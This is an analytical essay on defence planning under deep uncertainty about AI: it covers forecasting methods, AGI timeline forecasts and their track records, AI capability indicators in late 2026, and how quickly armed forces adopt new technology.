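# Defence Planning Under Deep Uncertainty About AI

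## Why defence plans depend on forecasts, and what deep uncertainty is

The European Parliament's *European capability development planning* (2024) defines defence planning as the process of establishing which forces and equipment a state or alliance requires to meet its objectives or counter threats. Planners also have to find the money, people and equipment to create those future forces. In operational planning, by contrast, commanders work out how to reach a particular goal with the troops and weapons they already have. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, defence planners have to look years further ahead and consider many more situations.

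Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates defence planning because it changes much faster than armed forces do. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, improve within months, while the design, construction and service life of a warship or aircraft span decades. Experts disagree about what the models will be able to do in five years, how quickly armed forces will adopt them, and what the consequences will be. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. It is a particular problem for defence ministries because they usually start from a forecast when they plan.

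### From forecast to force

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, summarized American defence planning in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). Officials envision a future, deduce requirements from it, and use those requirements to make and justify decisions about what to design and buy.

Suppose planners expect a war against a large armoured force on open ground. They derive a requirement from that forecast, such as the ability to destroy a given number of tanks at a given range. The requirement becomes a programme for a new missile or tank, with a schedule and a price. The programme then needs a share of every annual budget, as well as factories, crews, instructors, spare parts and bases. By the time troops receive a new tank, the forecast behind it may be fifteen years old, and the army will use the tank for at least another twenty.

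Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, set up the American system for this in 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon first issues planning guidance on priorities for the force. Each service turns the guidance into a five-year funding plan, and the first year of that plan becomes a budget request to Congress. The cycle typically begins more than two years before anyone spends the money. A separate process, JCIDS, identified gaps in military capability and validated the requirements for filling them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reported that a memo had ordered its abolition. The Congressional Budget Office normally bases its long-range cost projections on the five-year plan, but the Pentagon released no such plan in 2026. CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request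 and Plan for Funding* (2026) therefore bases its projections to 2040 on a single year's request, supplemented by the previous five-year plan and other documents. Despite both changes, planning still depends on forecasts, since someone has to decide what the force is for.

NATO follows a similar chain on a four-year cycle. According to NATO (2025), political guidance first lays down what kinds of operation the alliance must be ready for, how large they might be and how many it should be able to run. Two military commands turn this guidance into a single list of minimum requirements. The alliance then divides the list into targets for each member, helps members meet them and reviews the results. Planners divide the future into the short term (up to six years), the medium term (seven to nineteen years) and the long term (beyond nineteen years), and they concentrate on the first two.

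Large weapons outlast all of these planning periods. The F-35 fighter programme runs to 2088, and Congress's audit office, the GAO (2026), reports an estimate of $1.6 trillion to keep the American aircraft in service until then. The United States operates more than 800 of them and plans to buy about 1,700 more, roughly two-thirds of the planned fleet.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A poker player can calculate the odds of drawing a particular suit because the contents of the deck are known. Suppose four of the six cards a player can see, two in hand and four on the table, are hearts. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the last card completes the flush is 9 in 46, or about 20%. If the flush is sure to win, paying to see that card is profitable on average whenever the pot is more than 37/9, or about 4.1, times the price. The player can lose the hand and still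 have decided correctly, and other players can confirm this with the same arithmetic. Paul Davis of RAND, an American research organisation, gave poker odds in 2012 as an example of normal uncertainty, where people understand the phenomenon and know how to value the results.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. This is the usual definition, and it comes from the DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decision making under deep uncertainty. Under the version in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it is enough for any one of the three to be not known or not agreed.

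An engineer designing a tank for service in 2050 faces all of these uncertainties. Nobody has a tested model of how armies will fight by then. There is no agreed probability that the tank will fight in a forest, a desert or a city, or against a particular enemy, because nobody can calculate the odds as they could with a deck of cards. Generals may also disagree about how much speed to give up for protection against a weapon that some of them consider a passing nuisance. Research can reduce some of this uncertainty, but it will not turn the problem into one with known odds.

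A planner who knows the odds can choose the option with the best average result. When the odds are unknown, each party can calculate a different average from its own probabilities, so the argument over the plan becomes an argument over whose probabilities to use. RAND calls the usual procedure "predict-then-act" and recommends instead looking for a robust plan, which performs acceptably across many futures even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

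### Why ministries predict, and why long-range prediction fails

Danzig's main example is armoured vehicles. American planners saw the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, with its massive and rapid losses of equipment, as a preview of war with the Soviet Union. The Army revised its doctrine in 1976 and 1982 to reflect that view, and the revisions drove a modernisation programme that included the M1 Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. The Army received its first Abrams tanks in 1980 and later had to use its armoured vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan.

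A forecast from the 1970s largely determined what soldiers drove in the 2000s. Some of the resulting mismatch was easy to correct, such as camouflage in the wrong colours, and some was lucky. Planners had expected tank engagements in Europe at about 800 metres, but the Abrams tank's gun was accurate at up to three kilometres, which suited open desert. More seriously, the Abrams burned a great deal of fuel in places with few means of delivering it, and roadside bombs proved dangerous to tanks and especially to armoured personnel carriers. As late as 2002, according to an Army officer whom Danzig cites, an Army paper on the force of 2015 did not mention insurgencies or address how to counter such bombs. A defender of the original plan could reply that the vehicles did their main job if they helped to deter a Soviet attack, but nobody can test whether they did.

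Danzig set out ten propositions about failures of this kind and used the first four to diagnose their causes. He began by arguing that people rely on prediction all day, mostly with success, and dislike uncertainty enough to prefer bad news to not knowing. He cites a study of 107 colostomy patients, in which those who knew their condition was permanent were less depressed than those who might recover. The study is small and its investigators offered several explanations for the result, so it supports his general point only loosely.

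His second proposition is that the demand for prediction will always exceed the ability to supply it. Tell a national security adviser that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon, and the adviser will want to know when, how many, how reliable, on what missile and with what intent. Each good answer prompts a harder question, until the forecasters are guessing. Rivalry adds to the pressure, because each side fears that the other can see further. As evidence of failure Danzig listed what American defence planners in 1990 did not foresee: the break-up of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China, the end of Japan's growth, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The list is striking, but he picked it with hindsight and called it merely illustrative. Danzig himself warned against counting a forecaster's successes without the failures, and the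 same caution applies in reverse: a list of misses gives no rate of error without a count of the forecasts that held. (Systematic scoring of forecasts exists, and it is a better guide.)

The third proposition concerns the Pentagon. Officials who admit uncertainty weaken their claim on the budget. The modern American military also took shape after the Second World War and Korea, wars for which the country was widely thought unprepared, and it resolved to foresee the next one. McNamara then judged most investment against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, reasoning that a force able to handle that could handle anything smaller. The Soviet Union was a slow-moving and unusually predictable opponent, which reinforced the habit of relying on prediction.

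Cost accounting also encourages planners to rely on long-range forecasts. Danzig quotes two analysts of space programmes, Owen Brown and Paul Eremenko, who noticed that managers respond to expensive satellites by making them last longer, which lowers the cost per year. In an invented example, a $1 billion satellite costs $200 million a year if it lasts five years and $67 million a year if it lasts fifteen. The full saving depends on the forecast holding for all fifteen years. If the threat changes after five and the satellite cannot adapt, each useful year still costs $200 million.

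Danzig's fourth proposition is that better forecasters would not solve the problem. He borrowed a scale of uncertainty from Hugh Courtney, a management consultant. At the lowest level, a planner can see one clear future, such as military pay over the next few months. The second level has a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether Congress passes a budget, and the third has a range, such as the size of next year's budget. At the highest level, the possibilities have no known limit. A weapons programme involves all four levels, but where and how troops will use the weapon decades later is a question of the highest level. Danzig argued that error at that level comes from the nature of the problem. Technology, economics, politics and warfare all change and affect one another, so small causes can have very large effects. His example is a badly designed ballot paper in Florida in 2000,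 which probably cost Al Gore the presidency and so, quite plausibly, led to the war in Iraq.

He also used the stock market as evidence, since professionals there have abundant data but rarely beat the average for long. The comparison is weaker than it looks because share prices already reflect what other investors expect. Beating the market therefore means outguessing those investors, which is harder than being right about the world. The comparison fits best where an enemy sees a forecast and acts to make it wrong.

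Forecasting when something will happen is even harder than forecasting what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Investors knew such a war was possible but had no idea it was a month away. Danzig thought planning for several scenarios would help but would not solve these problems, and he devoted his other five propositions to ways of buying equipment that allow for wrong forecasts.

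### Three uncertainties about AI

People who argue about "the future of military AI" are often arguing about different things. One is technical progress, meaning what the models will be able to do, when, and at what cost. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security, including former Pentagon officials and heads of weapons laboratories, and some economists. Their central finding is that the future characteristics of AI are unclear enough to allow radically different, often incompatible, pictures of security. If the important capabilities need far more computing power than anyone has yet assembled, only the United States and perhaps China will have them, but if they need little, small groups might develop weapons that destabilise whole regions. The paper points out that lasers and hypersonic missiles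 are also hard to predict, but nobody seriously debates whether they will let small groups undermine states.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the interviewers that leaders hear from one side that "this will end the human race" and from the other that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". The second claim was out of date when he reported it, since frontier models were already solving some advanced mathematics problems, but it still reached decision-makers, which is part of the difficulty. The interviews are good evidence of how confused the advice is, but weaker evidence about AI itself. The acknowledgements name eighteen people, nearly all American and including OpenAI's chief economist, and the paper gives no count of who held which view.

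Adoption is the process by which an armed force turns an available technology into trained units, doctrine and routine use, and it can lag far behind the technology itself. Danzig, one of the eighteen, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". The paper compares the present with the early days of electricity, when factory owners simply used it to replace their central source of mechanical power and gained little.

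A technology's first military use also has knock-on effects, which lead to further effects. Pruet and colleagues give an example, which they do not present as a forecast. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The US Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Even with no AI on board, the last of them would first deploy when detection science was already fifty years beyond the level planners expected at the end of the boat's life.

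These uncertainties compound, because each affects the next. Danzig, writing about long-range forecasts in general, called it "wildly improbable" to get every variable right at once. Suppose a planner has a 70% chance of being right about technical progress, the same about adoption and the same about knock-on effects. If the three are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a model that people need less training to use, for example, would be adopted faster. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 70%. If they never overlap, the three 30% chances of error add up to 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of being right about everything. A planner who does not know how the three are linked can say only that the chance is between 10% and 70%, and under deep uncertainty even the initial 70% estimates are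 guesses.

The range of possible dates widens in the same way. Pruet and colleagues say that much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten. If an armed force then needed between three and fifteen years to absorb it (a range invented for illustration), routine use by troops could begin anywhere from five to twenty-five years from now.

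So a planner can be right about one of these and still end up with the wrong force. A ministry might correctly foresee rapid technical progress and retire older equipment to pay for units built around AI, but training and doctrine might then take ten years longer than it allowed. Another might correctly expect progress to slow and conclude that little will change, while a rival makes full use of existing models. Interviewees in several of the OpenAI interviews said that today's technology could reshape international security by itself. A navy could judge both progress and its own adoption well and fit its submarines with excellent AI, only for the same progress to make them easier to find. Errors can also cancel out, which may be worse in the long run because the planner learns to trust a bad method.

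Danzig and the OpenAI paper differ on what follows from this. Pruet and colleagues want AI laboratories to reduce the technical uncertainty soon, because they suspect that it has led governments to put off costly changes and so produced a period of "false stability". Danzig's second proposition suggests that better information will mostly produce demands for more of it. He also favoured improving foresight, but the two positions differ on how much a ministry should postpone until the uncertainty is reduced. Pruet and colleagues observe that the wait for much more capable AI, whether two years or ten, is very short by the standards of the institutions that have to respond, which weakens the case for delaying until the date is clearer.

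## Reading forecasts of AI capability

Published dates for very advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because forecasters predict different things or use methods that go wrong in different ways. Before relying on a date, a planner needs to know what event it refers to, how the forecaster arrived at it, and how accurate that method has been.

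In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main forecasting methods. They used language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. They describe the result as a broad synthesis, not a systematic review.

### What the date refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters use a stricter standard, requiring systems to match the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. Others define their target by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because of these different definitions, two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and still give dates decades apart.

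A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AI capability. The median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by noting that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but elsewhere they list the gap as an effect of wording. Wording seems at least as important as deployment, because a machine that does every task better than a person could presumably do every job, which makes the two answers hard to reconcile.

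Both dates also came forward in a single year, the first by 13 years (from 2060 in the equivalent 2022 survey to 2047) and the second by 48 (from 2164 to 2116). Anyone who quotes 2047 today is quoting opinions from 2023, before any of the current frontier models existed.

Even forecasters who share a definition may be predicting different stages. A capability first exists inside the company that developed it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later has a measurable effect on productivity or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A defence ministry's security staff may have to act at the earliest stage, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen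 is a concern as soon as it exists.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest way to forecast AI capability is to survey experts. People who build AI know the technical problems, and repeating the same questions shows how their opinions change. But expertise in a field does not guarantee skill at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the data on this are limited.

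Experts also disagree widely with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute project, repeatedly surveys experts and skilled forecasters. In 2025, a quarter of its experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. An AI-generated proof resolved one of these famous mathematics problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

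Forecasters often use the Brier score to compare a prediction with the outcome. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The confident experts score (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and the doubtful ones score (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. One question is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 30% chance often happen. Telling skill from luck takes many resolved questions, and no questions about the arrival of AGI have resolved.

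Crowd forecasts pool the judgement of many people. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users submit predictions and the site scores them once the answer is known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Both react to news faster than an annual survey and have good records on short-term, clearly worded questions.

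Market prices are hard to beat on such questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined results from ForecastBench, a public leaderboard of 527 human and AI forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because if all 527 had only matched the market, about 26 would still have appeared to beat it at the usual 5% threshold.

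Market prices are much less informative about the distant future. If a trader is certain that a contract will pay $1 in fifteen years but could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only 48 cents to them today (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁵), so the market might show a 48% chance for an event that traders consider certain. Few people trade such contracts, which also makes the price easier to manipulate. Forecasting sites also need a test that somebody can check, and passing a specific test is usually easier than achieving AGI in a broader sense. The median AGI date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

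Other forecasters build models around computing power, or "compute". They estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level system, often by reference to the human brain. They then project how much compute developers will be able to use, given hardware prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms. The forecast is the year when developers will have as much as they need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential of these, gave a median of about 2050. Later analyses of this kind, with newer data, give about 2030.

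Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so estimates of the training compute required can be very wrong. If the true requirement were 1,000 times the estimate, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year (it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010), developers would close the gap in a little over four years. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, they would need 17 years. The forecast date depends on uncertain estimates of both the requirement and the growth rate, and nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the main models. Their advantage is that they have written assumptions, so a critic can change one and see how the date changes.

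Trend extrapolation needs less theory. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a model that METR tested in December 2025 reached nearly five hours. Three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a working week. Models would reach that around September 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or around the end of 2026 if each took four. An armed force would want much better than even odds of success on most tasks, so it could rely on models only for shorter tasks than these.

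Trends can change, and a test can stop measuring the abilities people care about. Developers optimise for well-known tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Scores also reach a ceiling. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, the best models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the human expert level of about 90%, and the test was then of little use for comparing them.

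The starting value can also move the date by years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave less weight to time horizons because it is unclear what horizon would count as fully automated programming. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He expected the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

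Kokotajlo also took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR study. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings and delays the date to spring 2030. At the high end, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 on average, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved since then, but the experiment is a good reason to prefer measured uplift where it exists.

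### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of an American government tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups, however, had expected too little progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than anticipated on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and that superforecasters, despite their general skill at forecasting, underestimated AI progress the most.

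A later group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results. The participants were mostly junior AI professionals, recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

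| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
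| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some forecasts therefore look bolder against the survey's starting values than they were. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, so the benchmark was not an entirely independent test of o3.

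The forecasters did worse on consequences than on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which it did. Defence planners most need to know about consequences, so the good record on benchmarks is less reassuring than it looks. The record also doesn't show whose long-range view to trust, since Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

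Forecasts of dates have also been wrong, and been revised, in both directions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. That was their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. After ten months, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75% with more data. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

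By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, but he then moved it earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose to rely on alone rather than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

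Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The model they had published less than three months earlier gave such a speed-up by November a chance below 4%, even under its most aggressive settings. A fault in the model is a likelier explanation than chance. The forecasters looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion.

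The new forecast may be right, though it depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range. Its writers also want an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development, which is relevant when judging the forecast. The milestones in these updates differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but a programme office that had tied its schedule to this group's forecasts would have rewritten the schedule at least three times in nineteen months.

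### Three disputes behind the dates

Some disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition and the same data. Sarma and colleagues trace it to three disputes.

One open question is whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Those who think so point to scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement of models as developers add compute and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters see no reason for them to fail at any particular size. Critics doubt that this kind of improvement leads to general intelligence. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. A stronger version of this view is that current systems cannot invent the methods that would replace them. Developers may also use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear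 how far synthetic data can make up for the shortage.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems or only score higher on familiar kinds of test. Recent proofs in mathematics count against the claim that these systems cannot produce anything new. They are weaker evidence about other fields, because a computer can check whether a mathematical answer is correct but can't do the same for most military work.

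People also dispute how fast AI will spread through the economy once it is capable enough. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Those who expect slow change say that sign-ups are a poor guide to deep use, and that regulation, liability, reorganisation and public opposition will slow adoption. Those who expect fast change reply that a sufficiently capable system, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own installation. A forecaster can consistently expect AGI by 2030 and little economic transformation before the 2040s.

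Forecasters still disagree about how fast capability will grow once AI does most AI research. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly at first and dramatically later, with each improvement reaching the outside world before the next large one, which would give governments years to react. Others think AI that improves AI could compress years of progress into months or weeks, and that much of this could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to slow progress, so that a decade or more might separate automated research from AI far beyond human ability.

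If AI did 80% of the work on a research project instantly, and the other 20% took as long as before, the project would finish five times faster. Better AI would not speed it up further unless it also took over some of that 20%. People who expect rapid acceleration think it will, while those who expect bottlenecks think that part of the work will stay hard to automate for years. The share of AI research that AI does is therefore the most direct evidence, but a rising share may not mean that progress is speeding up, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the current rate.

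Expected dates for AGI vary widely with people's views of current methods. People who think these methods suffice, and that AI will speed up its own development, tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs some targeted new ideas expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who see fundamental limits in current methods expect it in the 2050s or later.

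### Capability in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

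Broader measures have also risen faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examines pretraining, an earlier stage of development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is evidence against an imminent plateau, at least at OpenAI. It is much less clear how a given fall in loss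 translates into useful ability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only the tasks staff chose to hand over, so they do not show how much of OpenAI's research AI could do.

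Reliability is still uneven, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

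Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so the error rate in ordinary use could well be lower. But small error rates compound in long tasks. If a job required 20 judgements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A planner in late 2026 has to allow for models that can prove a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859 and still misread a simple picture.

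### What a planner can take from a forecast

Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each one is, not how well it predicts a date. They give high ratings to capital investment, growth in compute, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and predictions of a specific year and forecasts of economic effects as low.

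The high rating for the shift in forecasts is debatable. The review treats surveys, markets and models as independent methods that agree, but it also notes that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Investment has a similar weakness as evidence. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, but the biggest spenders often predict the fastest progress, and some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind. Growth in compute is the easiest of the three to verify, though compute alone does not guarantee capability.

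These signals are still useful for judging direction. Capability is rising quickly, and the evidence from late 2026 gives planners no good reason to assume it is about to level off. AI research has stalled before, and a long stagnation remains possible, so it belongs among the futures to consider.

That range can be useful even when very wide. A navy that orders a frigate in 2027 might receive it in 2035 and keep it until 2065. The Metaculus date of 2033, the survey date of 2047 and many of the sceptics' dates all come before the ship retires. So the navy has good reason to ask how the frigate would cope with AGI, whether the navy's own or an enemy's, without deciding which forecaster is right.

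Forecasts also help a planner choose leading indicators, such as the length of task that AI can finish alone or the share of AI research that AI does, because each dispute between forecasters implies something that should happen early if one side is right.

Planners should not build a programme around the year a forecast gives. That year depends on a definition, a starting value and a growth rate, and reasonable changes to any of them can move it by years or decades. The latest forecast of 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but a forecast that alarms enough governments could lead them to slow it.

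## Estimating how fast armed forces will put AI to use

A frontier model may be able to plan the resupply of an army division years before any division relies on one to do it. Planners have to estimate that delay separately from progress in AI. Past technologies mostly spread slowly, but some armed forces have recently put AI to use quickly. Planners can estimate the delay by dividing adoption into steps and giving a range for how long each step could take.

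### From a capable model to routine use

An armed force first needs access to a model on terms that allow the intended use. Awarding the contract can be quick. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

The model then has to run on networks secure enough for military secrets, with data in a form it can use. This can take much longer. NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency, is merging several secret networks into one that serves 32 locations. It finalised the main contract in June 2025 and plans to accept the finished system at the end of 2027, about 30 months later.

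Testers also must find out where the system fails. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so they could approve it once. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly. Approvals for them therefore soon go out of date. Testing also needs staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that in 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, although staffing later partly recovered.

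Users need training in when to rely on the system as well as how to operate it. Sarma and colleagues describe a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Consultants who used it did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Models can do far more now, but users still need to know which tasks the models do badly.

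Doctrine is a force's agreed guidance on how it fights. For AI, it has to cover who may act on a system's recommendation and what they must check first. Finally, the force may have to reorganise. If software does most of the work of an eight-person planning cell, somebody has to decide what those eight people will do.

Project Maven, an American programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for possible threats, shows why the last step matters. Its image-recognition models worked, but they were of little use to analysts who still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and a stack of slides. According to Stanley, the breakthrough came when engineers worked alongside users and built the tools around the users' decisions.

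### What earlier technologies suggest

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his argument, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations.

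In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) observes that it is hard to make the case for disruptive change in a force that believes it is already ahead. One of his examples is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they thought of the carrier as a source of spotter planes for their battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

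On this theory, software that helps existing analysts find objects in photographs should spread faster than swarms of cheap drones that make large warships look obsolete, because the software requires little reorganisation, while the swarms threaten budgets, careers and whole branches of a navy. A single adoption date for "military AI" would hide that difference. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, and he left open whether military uses would stay close enough to commercial products to spread quickly. They evidently have for headquarters work, since American commanders now use a commercial model in war.

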